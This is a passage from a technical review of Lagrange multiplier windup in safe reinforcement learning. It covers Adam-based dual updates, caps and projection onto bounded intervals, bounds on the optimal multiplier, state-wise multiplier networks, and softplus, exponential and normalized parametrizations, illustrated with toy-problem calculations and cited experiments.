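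In another of their experiments, each layer had its own density limit of 10%. Under the basic update, the sparsest layer lost almost all its active parameters, and training accuracy was 71%. Resetting each multiplier to zero as soon as its layer met the limit gave 83% accuracy, with small violations. An emptied layer is perhaps a classifier's closest equivalent to a robot that has stopped moving. Unlike a robot, a classifier gets the same training images whatever its state, so these results provide no evidence about the loss of informative data.

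Low activity alone is not evidence of windup. Tetteh and Fleming compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also used scores from an image-recognition model. In their hardest driving task, 28.6% of the new version's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. The new version changed both the reward and the multiplier update, but in their analysis of a racing task, the change to the update had a negligible effect on λ. The multiplier therefore probably didn't cause the extra inactivity.

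Final averages are even harder to interpret. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Lagrangian baseline on a two-legged walking robot with a cost limit of 333. The baseline averaged a cost of 295 and a return of 2,785, while the paper's own method reached a return of 3,572 at a cost of 313. The baseline's low return and below-limit cost suggest that its policy may have been over-conservative, but its results varied widely between runs, and final averages don't show whether λ was still high.

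### Adam on the multiplier

Many implementations replace the basic dual update with Adam, the optimizer most commonly used for neural networks. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, use it in their version of PPO-Lagrangian. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. With the error e = J_C − d, the rules, as given in the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) but with the sign changed so that λ rises during violations, are

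m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)e,

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)e²,

λ ← max(0, λ + α m̂/(√v̂ + ε)),

where α is the step size, m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

While the error is constant, m̂ equals e and √v̂ equals |e|, so λ moves by α per iteration regardless of how large the violation is. In the toy problem, 100 iterations at a cost of 100 would raise λ by 100α. With α = 0.01, that is an increase of 1, whereas the basic update reaches 75 with the same step size. Under Adam, λ's peak therefore depends mainly on how long the violation lasts. The number of updates also limits λ. Tetteh and Fleming's standard runs had 50 epochs with one multiplier update each, so λ could rise by only about 50α even though it had no upper bound. If λ* is higher than that, training will end before λ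 reaches it.

λ starts to fall only some time after the error turns negative. Suppose the error switches from +75 to −25 after 100 iterations, as it nearly does in the toy problem. The average m stays positive for another 13 iterations, during which λ rises by about 5α more. Sohrabi and colleagues describe the general fault, which is that positive momentum makes the multiplier increase more strongly just when feasibility is improving.

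The fall is also slow at first. The large early errors remain in v, which averages over roughly 1,000 updates, so √v̂ is still about 65 when m̂ approaches −25. λ therefore falls at a little over a third of the speed at which it rose, close to the one-third ratio under the basic update. The fall speeds up as v̂ shrinks, and λ returns to zero after about 240 iterations, compared with 300 under the basic update.

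If the cost settles at 24, just under the limit, Adam again speeds up the fall in λ only gradually. After another 1,000 updates, √v̂ is still about 17, so λ falls by about α/17 per iteration. With enough updates and no other large error, λ would fall by close to α per iteration despite the small gap, but many runs are too short for that.

Sohrabi and colleagues also tested Adam on the 30% density limit. At the step size of 0.0008 that they used for all the multiplier updates, Adam overshot into low density like the basic update, but its multiplier came down quickly afterwards. The final density was 2.6 points under the limit instead of 13.9. Other step sizes gave very different results:

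| Adam step size | Final density compared with the limit | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 21.7 points over | 98.3% |
| 0.00008 | 6.9 points under | 97.1% |
| 0.0008 | 2.6 points under | 96.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.7 points under | 94.6% |
| 0.08 | 5.5 points under | 87.8% |

The smallest step size never met the limit. As the step size increased among the others, the distance from the limit first shrank and then grew, which makes Adam's step size hard to tune. Accuracy fell with each increase, even when the final density moved closer to the limit. With a step size of 0.01, the network ended almost at the limit but was less accurate than the much sparser network from the basic update. This is probably because the larger steps briefly produced a very high multiplier, and the network then recovered its density but not its accuracy. A final cost close to the limit therefore doesn't prove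 that λ stayed reasonable during training.

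## Caps and projection, and what they do to feasibility

The most direct way to stop λ from climbing too far is to give it an upper bound as well as a lower one:

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))).

Optimization researchers call capping λ projection onto the interval [0, λ_max], because it moves λ to the nearest point of the interval. In the basic dual update, the cap works like the clamp on an integrator, so λ starts to fall in the first iteration in which the policy is under the constraint limit.

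### Two caps in the toy problem

In the toy problem with a slow learner, the cost stayed at 100 for the first 100 iterations and λ reached 75. With a cap of 2, λ reaches the cap in the third iteration and stays there until the policy responds. The policy's cost is then 6.25 and its return is 25, half the return possible within the limit. λ falls to 1.1 in 7 iterations, compared with about 302 without the cap. With the cap, it would still take 7 iterations if the early violation had lasted ten times as long.

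A cap of 0.5 keeps λ below λ* = 1. The best policy at λ = 0.5 has a cost of 100, four times the limit. Each update would raise λ further, but the cap prevents this, so the agent keeps violating the limit however long training lasts.

| Cap | Return when the policy first responds | Iterations until λ falls to 1.1 | Final cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 0.8 | 62.5 | – | 39.1 |
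| 2 | 25 | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 42 | 25 |
| None | 0.7 | 302 | 25 |

In this example, setting the cap too high only wastes training time, but setting it too low makes the agent permanently unsafe.

A moderate cap also makes over-conservative collapse less likely. In the earlier example, the risky trip to a goal stops being worthwhile at weights above 50. With a cap of 10, the trip is always worth at least 0.8, so the agent keeps visiting goals and collecting useful data.

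Even a cap above λ* can lead to more violations if the policy responds to λ with a delay. Suppose the policy responds to the value λ had 100 iterations earlier. Without a cap, λ keeps the agent safe for about four fifths of each cycle, and the cost averages about 20. With a cap of 2, λ falls back to zero within about 10 iterations of the policy's response, so the next violation starts much sooner. The cost is then 100 for almost half the time and averages about 52, more than twice the limit.

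The cap causes this by deleting part of the record. Without a cap, each update leaves λ at least as large as its old value plus η(J_C − d). If λ starts at zero, then after K iterations

average of (J_C − d) ≤ λ_K / (ηK).

If λ stays below some fixed value, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the average cost cannot stay above the limit. When a cap clips λ, the sum omits part of the violation and the inequality can fail, so a convergence proof for a capped multiplier has to bound the violation in some other way.

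### Safeguards in nonlinear programming

Caps on multipliers were in use in nonlinear programming before they reached safe RL. Birgin, De Marchi and Mehlitz (2026), in *Elastically safeguarded augmented Lagrangian methods*, trace their history. Hestenes and Powell independently introduced the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty for violations to the ordinary one. In the notation of safe RL, the effective weight on cost becomes

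max(0, λ + ρ (J_C − d)),

where ρ is called the penalty factor. λ carries the memory of past violations, while the second term depends only on the present one.

The original method put no bound on λ, so on nonconvex problems the multipliers could diverge even while the solver's candidate solutions approached a feasible point. To address this, Conn, Gould and Toint's solver LANCELOT updates the multipliers only after the violation has shrunk enough, and raises ρ otherwise. Andreani, Birgin, Martínez and Schuverdt instead clipped the multiplier estimates to a fixed range. This safeguard became part of the solver ALGENCAN and is still used for its effect on global convergence, meaning convergence from poor starting points. *Convergence of the Safeguarded Augmented Lagrangian Method under the Polyak-Lojasiewicz constraint qualification* (2026), for example, keeps the multipliers for inequality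 constraints within [0, u_max].

ALGENCAN's default cap is about 10¹⁶, so it rarely matters. Birgin and colleagues also tried smaller caps on 774 test problems, with two of the solver's helper procedures switched off. The six settings gave identical behaviour on only 50 problems. On the other 724, they counted how often the solver found a point that met the optimality conditions to within 10⁻⁸:

| Cap on the multipliers | Points meeting the optimality conditions |
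|---|---|
| 0 | 136 |
| 1 | 309 |
| 1,000 | 457 |
| 1,000,000 or more | 483 |

The number of feasible points hardly changed, ranging from 662 to 670. Small caps made it harder to reach an exact solution, but the solver could still enforce the constraints by raising ρ.

In the toy problem with λ capped at 0.5, adding a quadratic penalty also lowers the final cost, from 100 to 25.5 with ρ = 1 and to 25.05 with ρ = 10. The basic dual update in safe RL has no quadratic term, so λ alone has to enforce the limit. ALGENCAN's tolerance of small caps is therefore weak evidence of how low a cap can safely be in PPO-Lagrangian.

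### An upper bound on λ*

A cap should be no lower than λ*, which the designer does not know. However, any policy that meets the limit with room to spare gives an upper bound on it. Let π̄ be such a policy and ξ its slack, so that J_C(π̄) = d − ξ with ξ > 0. Since the duality gap is zero, the largest value of the Lagrangian at λ* is the best feasible return, J_R(π*). The value for π̄ cannot be larger than that:

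J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π̄) − λ* (J_C(π̄) − d) = J_R(π̄) + λ* ξ.

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ.

The right-hand side is the average return lost per unit of cost removed when the agent moves from the best feasible policy to π̄. λ* is this rate for the first small step. Because the curve of best return against cost is concave, removing each further unit of cost loses at least as much return as removing the one before, so the average is at least λ*.

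*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) applies this bound from convex optimization to constrained decision processes. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to set its cap. If π̄ meets each of several limits with slack ξ, the same argument bounds the sum of the optimal multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives this bound as 1/ξ, which follows when returns differ by at most 1.

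In the toy problem, a policy that does nothing has zero cost, zero return and a slack of 25. This gives a bound of 50/25 = 2, the higher of the two caps discussed at the start. A policy with a cost of 16, a return of 40 and a slack of 9 gives a tighter bound of 1.11.

Both calculations use the best feasible return of 50, which is unknown before training. A designer can replace it with a return that no policy can exceed, here 100. The bound from the idle policy then rises to 4, and the bound from the policy with a cost of 16 rises to 6.7. When the estimate of the best return is crude, a policy with plenty of slack gives a tighter bound.

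Ding and colleagues assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The optimal multiplier λ* is therefore at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the slack. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 4 for a slack of 25 and 100 for a slack of 1.

Ding and colleagues consider it mild to assume that the designer knows ξ, because a strictly feasible policy is usually known in advance. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) likewise states that many practical problems satisfy the assumption trivially, and adds that the structure of a specific problem often gives a better bound. The assumption is reasonable when the agent has the option of doing nothing. If a robot that stands still incurs no cost, its slack is the whole limit d. In the goal task that Spoor and colleagues tested, agents averaged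 a return of 22.8 at a limit of 25. If that return was close to the best possible, λ* was at most about 0.9.

Standing still is not always safe, though. A robot may start inside a hazard, or an obstacle may move into the robot. The designer then has to train a cautious policy first and estimate its cost from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the estimate is 24, give or take 1, and the limit is 25. The slack could be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the best return is 50 and the cautious policy's return is unknown, the bound on λ* could be 25 or any larger number. The bound is therefore least useful in tasks where the limit is hard to meet, which are also the most prone to a long early violation.

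### Why proofs use a wider interval

Ding and colleagues project λ onto [0, 2/((1 − γ)ξ)], which is twice as wide as the bound requires. They need the extra width to show that the policy meets the limit.

At a weight of exactly λ*, the penalty for a small violation roughly cancels the return it adds. In the toy problem, raising the cost from 25 to 26 adds 0.99 to the return and incurs a penalty of 1, so the agent is worse off by only 0.01. Comparing policies at this weight in a proof therefore barely separates the feasible policy from the infeasible one. At a weight of 2, the same violation leaves the agent worse off by 1.01.

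More generally, a policy that exceeds the limit by τ can gain at most λ*τ in return. If the comparison weight C is at least 2λ*, the violation costs the agent at least

(C − λ*) τ ≥ Cτ/2

on balance. Suppose that the proof has shown, for some policy π, that

J_R(π*) − J_R(π) + C · max(0, J_C(π) − d) ≤ δ.

The violation is then at most 2δ/C. The rest of the argument shows that δ shrinks during training by comparing the multipliers used in training with the fixed weight C, so C must lie inside the interval. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* widens its interval differently, by adding a constant r to an upper bound on λ*. The penalty for each unit of violation then exceeds the reward gained from it by at least r.

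Ding and colleagues prove that, for policies stored as a table of action probabilities, the average shortfall in return after T iterations is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), and the average violation is at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T). With γ = 0.99, the first bound drops below 1, or 1% of the largest possible return, only after 4.9 billion iterations. The PPO-Lagrangian runs of Spoor and colleagues had about 1,750 multiplier updates. Training may converge far faster than the worst-case bound, but the theorem can't be used to predict how a cap affects a run of that length. It also bounds only averages over all the policies in a run, so the last policy may still violate the limit.

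Tessler and colleagues also project λ onto [0, λ_max], but their result does not require a well-chosen cap. Under their assumption about local minima of the cost, λ_max can even be infinite, because a λ that keeps growing eventually pushes the policy to a feasible point, though its return may be very low.

### Caps that grow during training

A designer who cannot calculate a safe cap can start with a guess and raise it. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) does this for limits on rare, high-cost episodes, including a constraint on the conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. The paper describes the projection of λ onto [0, λ_max] as necessary for convergence. If λ converges to within a small tolerance of λ_max, the algorithm doubles λ_max and continues training.

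In the toy problem with an initial cap of 0.5, λ first settles at 0.5, so the algorithm doubles the cap to 1. λ then settles at 1, the correct value, but because λ is again at the cap, the algorithm doubles the cap to 2. λ stays at 1, now well below the cap, and training stops. The method trains to convergence three times, and the agent violates the limit throughout the first round.

The elastic safeguard of Birgin and colleagues can raise the cap before the solver converges. Whenever the violation fails to shrink by a set factor between two iterations, the solver multiplies the penalty parameter ρ by 10 and the cap by 2 or 3. Their proof requires the cap to grow more slowly than ρ. With a starting cap of 1 that could triple, the solver reached 33 to 36 fewer points meeting the optimality conditions than with starting caps of 1,000 or more. With a fixed cap of 1, it had reached 174 fewer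 such points than with the largest caps.

The faster rule would be risky in safe RL because it could raise the cap during a long early violation, before the policy has learned to avoid cost, and so allow the overshoot that the cap was meant to prevent. Chow and colleagues largely avoid this by waiting until λ has converged, but this makes training much longer.

### Caps in papers and software

Published methods differ widely in their upper bounds, and some have none:

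| Method or software | Upper bound on the multiplier |
|---|---|
| ALGENCAN | about 10¹⁶ by default |
| Chow and colleagues | doubles when λ settles at it |
| Tessler and colleagues | λ_max, which may be infinite |
| Ding and colleagues | 2/((1 − γ)ξ) |
| Liebeskind and colleagues (heat pump) | 100 |
| Stooke and colleagues | none |
| OmniSafe, documented settings | none |

OmniSafe's documentation mentions overshoot as a known problem of Lagrangian methods. It lists four settings for the multiplier (the cost limit, the starting value of λ, its learning rate and its optimizer), and the update rule it gives keeps λ from falling below zero but sets no upper bound.

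*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) also leaves λ uncapped, but reduces the policy's learning rate as λ grows. One of its two rules sets the learning rate to 0.001/(λ + 3). The policy needs smaller steps when λ is large because the gradient of the Lagrangian changes faster. When a simulated car was trained with λ fixed, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but worse at λ = 5.

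Lowering the learning rate as λ rises makes training more stable but could prolong the effects of windup. At λ = 75, the rule gives a learning rate about 20 times lower than at λ = 1. The agent would then be very slow to relearn how to earn reward until λ came down. With λ capped at 2, the learning rate could never fall below 0.0002, compared with 0.00033 at λ = 0.

Tessler and colleagues did not vary the cap, but their fixed-weight runs give an idea of how much it could matter. The six robots with the 25% torque limit gave these results:

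| Robot | Torque at weight 0.1 | Torque at weight 100 | Reward at weight 0.1 | Reward at weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 2.4% | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 13.6% | 17.8% | 823.5 | 266.1 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 14.3% | 865.9 | 329.4 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 30.5% | 1,151.8 | 119.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9% | 13.9% | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 16.7% | 1,012.2 | 957.2 |

For the swimmer, a cap of 0.1 would probably be too low, since a fixed weight of 0.1 left its torque well above the limit. Four of the other robots were far below the limit at 0.1, and a weight of 100 lowered their reward without any clear gain in safety. A cap of 100 would therefore give them little protection against over-conservatism. The humanoid did not meet the limit at either weight, yet it reached 24.3% when the weight adapted during training. What an agent learns depends on how the weight changes during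 training as well as on its final size. A fixed weight of 100 is also harsher than a cap of 100, because a capped multiplier starts low and may spend only part of the run at the cap.

The walking robot Walker2d is a hard case for any cap. Trained without a penalty, it averaged 24.6% torque and a reward of 3,364, so the limit did not reduce the achievable reward and λ* was about zero. With the adaptive weight, it ended at 25.2% torque and a reward of 592. If overshoot in λ caused the loss, only a cap close to zero would have prevented it, and that cap would have been useless for the swimmer. Since λ* also scales with the size of the rewards, a cap that works for one task rarely works for another.

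### Limits that no policy can meet

If even the safest policy has a cost above the limit, an uncapped λ grows without bound, and the policy loses more and more reward for smaller and smaller reductions in cost. With a cap, λ stops at λ_max, and training settles on the best policy for that weight. This policy exceeds the limit by more than the safest policy does, but it earns more reward.

To make the toy limit infeasible, add an unavoidable cost of 30 to every policy and keep the limit at 25. The best policy for a weight λ now has a total cost of 30 + 25/λ² and, as before, a return of 50/λ:

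| Cap | Final cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 36.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 30.25 | 5 |
| None | approaches 30 | approaches 0 |

Without a cap, λ exceeds 50 after 1,000 iterations, and the return is below 1. Raising the cap from 2 to 10 lowers the cost by 6 units and the return by 20. The dual update provides no way to judge whether that trade is worthwhile. By choosing a cap, the designer sets how much return to give up for each unit of cost reduction, a choice that the cost limit was supposed to make unnecessary. This happened with the heat-pump agents of Liebeskind and colleagues, whose comfort limit was unattainable.

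A multiplier can stay at its cap while the cost exceeds the limit for at least three reasons: the cap may be lower than λ*, the limit may be infeasible, or the policy may still be learning. Chow and colleagues double the cap each time λ settles at it, which can partly distinguish the first two. If the limit is feasible with slack and training finds good policies, the doubling ends once the cap is above λ*. If the limit is infeasible, λ settles at every new cap and the doubling never ends. Chow and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that some policy meets the limit with slack.

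Nonlinear programming has a more direct test. Birgin and colleagues prove that, within a bounded number of iterations, their method finds either an approximate solution or a point that still violates the constraints although small changes can hardly reduce the violation. They call the second outcome a certificate of local infeasibility, but a feasible point may still exist further away. A rough equivalent in safe RL is to train an agent to minimize cost alone. If its cost stays above the limit, the limit is probably infeasible, unless the training itself failed.

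### A multiplier for every state

A limit on the expected cost of an episode allows an agent to be unsafe in a few states if it is safe in most others. Some designers want the agent to be safe from every state in which it may start, so each of these states needs its own limit and its own multiplier, λ(s). If the states are continuous, there are infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network has to compute λ(s) from the state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a single multiplier makes the agent too cautious in safe areas and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones.

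In some states, no policy can satisfy the limit, such as when a car is already too close to a wall to brake in time. λ(s) then rises at every update of that state and has no finite value to converge to. This growth is useful because it marks a state that the car must avoid entering.

A cap on the multiplier hides the difference between states that no policy can make safe and states that only need a large multiplier. Suppose that two states have optimal multipliers of 3 and 40, and a third has no optimal multiplier because no policy can make it safe. With a cap of 20, the network would give them 3, 20 and 20. The second and third states would look equally dangerous, although a better policy could make the second one safe. The second state would also get only half the multiplier it needs.

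Without a cap, however, the hopeless states would gradually dominate the policy's training, because their weights would keep growing while the others stayed finite. A rising λ(s) is also an unreliable sign of a hopeless state early in training, when it rises in many states because the agent has not yet learned to brake. Growth suggests that a state is hopeless only if it continues after the policy has stopped improving. A designer could cap the weight for training and record the uncapped sum separately, for diagnosis only.

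ALaM, the 2026 network, caps the penalty factor ρ but not λ(s). Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps after state s, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. In theory F(s) should be zero, but the experiments allow a tolerance d of 0.1. A single unsafe step 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37, which exceeds the tolerance, while one 230 steps ahead counts as just under 0.1 and is allowed.

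Because the limit is d = 0.1 rather than zero, λ(s) can fall while F(s) is below 0.1. With a limit of zero, no policy could have any slack, so the slack bound would not apply and λ(s), like a single multiplier with that limit, could never fall.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy learns with an effective weight of max(0, λ(s) + ρ(F(s) − d)) in each state. The second term responds at once to a violation and disappears with it, so it does not wind up.
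2. After every 200 policy updates, the algorithm calculates this same expression as a target for each sampled state. It then takes five small gradient steps that bring the network's output closer to the targets.
3. If the typical size of the violations is greater than 1/ρ, the algorithm raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5. A fivefold increase takes 162 such steps.

Usually, the algorithm applies the dual update directly to the network's parameters, so a change meant for one state spreads to others by an uncontrolled amount. The network may penalize safe states close to a hazard, or it may lose a penalty that is still needed because the agent has started visiting other states. Step 2 instead fits the network to explicit targets, which reduces this problem, though any network still generalizes between similar states.

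The cap on ρ limits how fast λ(s) can grow but not how large it can get. If F(s) cannot fall below 0.5 in some state, then at ρ = 5 the target is always at least 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2 above the network's current output, so the output keeps rising. The paper does not examine such states. Its convergence proof assumes that an optimal multiplier function exists, which is false if no policy can satisfy the constraint from a substantial set of starting states. The proof also assumes that F(s) is a convex function of the policy in every state, that each policy update finds the exact optimum, and that the network can represent any multiplier function.

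The paper compares ALaM with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per task of 4 million steps each. ALaM and most of the baselines are built on SAC, so differences between those methods come mainly from how they handle safety. ALaM had the highest returns and among the lowest costs when results were averaged over the last tenth of training and scaled within each task. An earlier multiplier network, trained with the direct update, oscillated strongly and ended with lower returns. ALaM also oscillated more and performed worse when it used the direct update instead of the regression. The paper has no comparable test for the maximum of ρ, so it is unclear how much that cap contributes.

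Maps of the learned λ(s) for a robot driving to a goal show that, at higher speeds, ALaM gave lower multipliers inside the obstacles, which the robot would soon leave, and higher ones around them, where it would need more room to brake. The earlier network gave almost the same high multiplier everywhere at high speed, so its multipliers cannot identify the dangerous states and penalize the agent in safe ones too.

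## Changing the variable: softplus, exponential and normalized weights

A cap acts on λ directly. Other implementations store a different variable and compute either λ or the cost term's share of the objective from it. They usually do this to keep λ non-negative or the policy's steps small, but it also affects how fast λ rises and unwinds.

In their Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues require λ ≥ 0 without specifying how a program should keep it there. The basic dual update does it with the cut-off at zero. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still uses that rule, applied to the average cost of the worst recent episodes. Alternatively, the program can store a free parameter x, which may take any value, and compute

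λ = softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x).

Softplus is a smooth version of the cut-off. It gives 5.007 at x = 5, 0.69 at x = 0 and 0.007 at x = −5, and it never reaches zero.

The programmer then has to choose whether the optimizer minimizes −x(J_C − d) or −λ(J_C − d). Both losses are consistent with a paper that states only λ ≥ 0, but they change λ at very different speeds. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement links to the baselines' code, released as Safety Starter Agents. Anyone who reimplements PPO-Lagrangian from the paper alone may use a different update from the one in that code.

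### When x accumulates the violation

With the loss −x(J_C − d), a gradient step is

x ← x + η (J_C − d).

Setting λ = softplus(x) gives the basic dual update without the cut-off. Above about x = 5, softplus(x) is almost equal to x, so λ climbs and unwinds as it does under the basic update. In the toy problem with a slow learner, λ again peaks at about 75 and takes about 300 iterations to fall to 1.1.

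Without the cut-off, x can also fall far below zero during safe training, like the unclamped sum of an inactive constraint described earlier. Suppose a robot needs 400 iterations to learn to walk and incurs no cost until then. With d = 25 and η = 0.01, x falls by 0.25 per iteration and reaches −100. As in the toy problem, the robot then starts walking through hazards at a cost of 100, and its policy does not change until λ exceeds 0.5. This takes 133 iterations because x rises by only 0.75 per iteration, and the robot's cost stays at four times the limit throughout. With the basic dual update, λ would have been 0.75 after the first violation.

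A floor on x prevents this windup at the lower bound. If x cannot fall below −5, the delay shrinks from 133 iterations to 7, and λ can still fall to 0.007.

### When the gradient passes through softplus

With the loss −λ(J_C − d), the chain rule adds the slope of softplus, which is e^x/(1 + e^x). Because e^λ = 1 + e^x, this slope equals 1 − e^(−λ), and the step becomes

x ← x + η (1 − e^(−λ)) (J_C − d).

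For a small step, the change in λ is the change in x times the slope, so the slope enters twice:

Δλ ≈ η (1 − e^(−λ))² (J_C − d).

The squared factor determines how fast λ moves compared with the basic dual update:

| λ | Speed relative to the basic dual update |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% |

A large λ therefore unwinds no faster than before, and a small λ hardly moves. In the walking example, x falls only to about −4.6 over the 400 safe iterations, compared with −100, but λ is then 0.01. At that value, a violation raises λ at a ten-thousandth of the normal speed, and λ takes about 135 iterations to exceed 0.5.

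The two delays are nearly equal because, for small steps, x − e^(−x) changes by η(J_C − d) per iteration. Its slope, 1 + e^(−x), cancels the slope of softplus. It is therefore a running sum of violations without a cut-off, and λ still depends on the whole history of the run, though through a different function. The earlier minimum of three safe iterations for each unsafe one therefore holds under either loss.

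This version needs a higher floor. A floor of −5 would have no effect in the example, since x never gets that low. A floor of −2 cuts the delay to 11 iterations, but λ then cannot fall below 0.13, so the objective still penalizes cost when the limit does not bind.

Adam reduces the difference between the two losses because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. This largely cancels the extra slope as long as the slope changes slowly, so the parameter x moves by roughly Adam's step size per iteration under either loss.

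### Exponential multipliers

With λ = e^x and x accumulating the violation, each update multiplies λ:

λ ← λ · e^(η(J_C − d)).

At η = 0.01, an iteration without cost multiplies λ by e^(−0.25), or 0.78. λ falls from 75 to 2 in about 15 iterations, compared with almost 300 under the basic dual update. But an iteration at a cost of 100 multiplies λ by 2.1. After 100 such iterations, λ is about 4 × 10³², and unwinding it still takes about 300 iterations.

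A fairer comparison gives both rules the same peak. If λ starts at 1, a step size of 0.000576 makes the exponential rule reach 75 after the same 100 iterations. Their recoveries look like this:

| Iterations since the policy first responded | λ, basic update | Return | λ, exponential | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0.7 | 75 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 25 | 2 | 4.3 | 11.5 |
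| 300 | 1.2 | 42 | 1.4 | 35 |
| 350 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.1 | 45 |

The exponential rule removes most of the excess early, when λ is furthest from its optimum, so the agent spends less time with almost no reward signal. However, λ approaches the optimum more slowly at the end. Both recoveries take more than 300 iterations.

Choosing the step size in this comparison requires knowing how long the early violation will last. If it lasts 200 iterations instead of 100, the basic update's peak doubles to 150, while the exponential rule's peak is squared, to about 5,600. An uncapped exponential multiplier is therefore risky for tasks in which the policy learns safe behaviour late.

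Passing the gradient through the exponential makes the rule much more violent. The slope of e^x is λ itself, so

Δλ ≈ η λ² (J_C − d)

for small steps, and the steps do not stay small. From λ = 1, with η = 0.01 and a cost of 100, three updates give 2.1, 10.4 and about 24,500, and the fourth exceeds the largest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent. The fall is as extreme. At λ = 75, one iteration without cost lowers x by 18.75, which takes λ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. At that size λ barely responds, and the agent could violate the limit for some 2.5 million iterations before λ recovered. Adam would prevent steps of this size, since it limits how far x moves in each iteration.

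With a softplus or exponential multiplier, λ moves in the same direction as in the basic update, rising whenever the cost exceeds the limit. It therefore also peaks around when the agent becomes safe, and it can never fall if the limit is zero.

### Dividing the objective by 1 + λ

Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep the policy's steps at a consistent size. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy gradient becomes

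(1 − u) ∇J_R − u ∇J_C.

The weights 1 − u and u add up to 1, so the combined gradient cannot be longer than the longer of the reward and cost gradients. Without the division by 1 + λ, it could be up to 76 times that length at λ = 75. For a fixed λ, the division does not change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's penalized return by the same positive number.

Keeping the weight u between 0 and 1 bounds only the step size, not the multiplier λ, which the program still stores. As λ unwinds, u barely changes until the end. For example, when λ falls from 75 to 25, u falls only from 0.987 to 0.962. A plot of u can look flat for hundreds of iterations while the stored λ is falling. This resembles strict windup, with u stuck near its upper bound.

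Dividing by 1 + λ may even delay recovery. Once an agent at λ = 75 stops incurring cost, only the reward gradient remains, and the division shrinks it to 1/76 of its size. Using an optimizer such as Adam for the policy would restore much of the lost step size, but only after its running average of the squared gradient had fallen.

Stooke and colleagues used the division in all their experiments, including those with the basic dual update. With that update, costs still oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. On the four-legged robot's button task, they oscillated at limits from 50 to 200. The drop in return at high multiplier step sizes, described earlier, also occurred with the division in place. OmniSafe's PPOLag code includes the division too, although the objective in the library's documentation does not show it. Results from that code, such as those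 of Spoor and colleagues, therefore apply to the divided objective.

Storing u itself would be a real change, and Stooke and colleagues note that it could work better in some cases, but they left the experiments to future work. In the toy problem, suppose the program adds η(J_C − d) to u with η = 0.001 and cuts u off at 0 and 1. During the early violation, u reaches 1 within 14 iterations and stays there. Once the policy responds, u needs about 27 iterations to fall to 0.52, which corresponds to λ = 1.1, however long the violation lasted. The cut-off at 1 shortens the recovery by clamping the stored sum. But u = 1 corresponds to an infinite λ, so the agent ignores reward completely until the violation ends. Cutting u off at 0.9 would avoid this, and is the same as capping λ at 9.

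### Scaling by the ratio of gradient norms

Since λ* scales with the size of the rewards, a designer who rescales the rewards also has to change the multiplier's starting value and step sizes. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient at each iteration:

(1 − u) ∇J_R − u β ∇J_C, with β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the gradient. Reward and cost then contribute equally at λ = 1, whatever their units. In practice they smooth β with a running average.

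They tested this on a point-like robot driving to goals with a cost limit of 25, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The multiplier update combined the integral with a small term proportional to the current violation. Without the scaling, the three runs differed greatly. The run with tenfold rewards behaved as if its controller settings were ten times smaller, and its λ had not reached its full value by the end. With the scaling, return, cost and λ followed nearly the same curves in all three runs. The method also worked with a purely integral update and on the four-legged robot. An alternative that measured how far reward and cost each changed the policy's behaviour, instead of the length of the gradients, also worked but gave less uniform curves.

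These experiments matter for windup because the same peak in λ is more harmful when λ* is small. In the toy problem, multiplying rewards by 0.1 lowers λ* to 0.1, so a λ of 75 is 750 times too high. Multiplying them by 10 raises λ* to 10, and the same λ is only 7.5 times too high. Gradient scaling makes the overshoot equally severe in both cases, so step sizes and caps are easier to carry over between tasks. It does not bound λ or change the accumulation. The experiments varied the reward scale and the controller settings but did not include a deliberately prolonged early violation.

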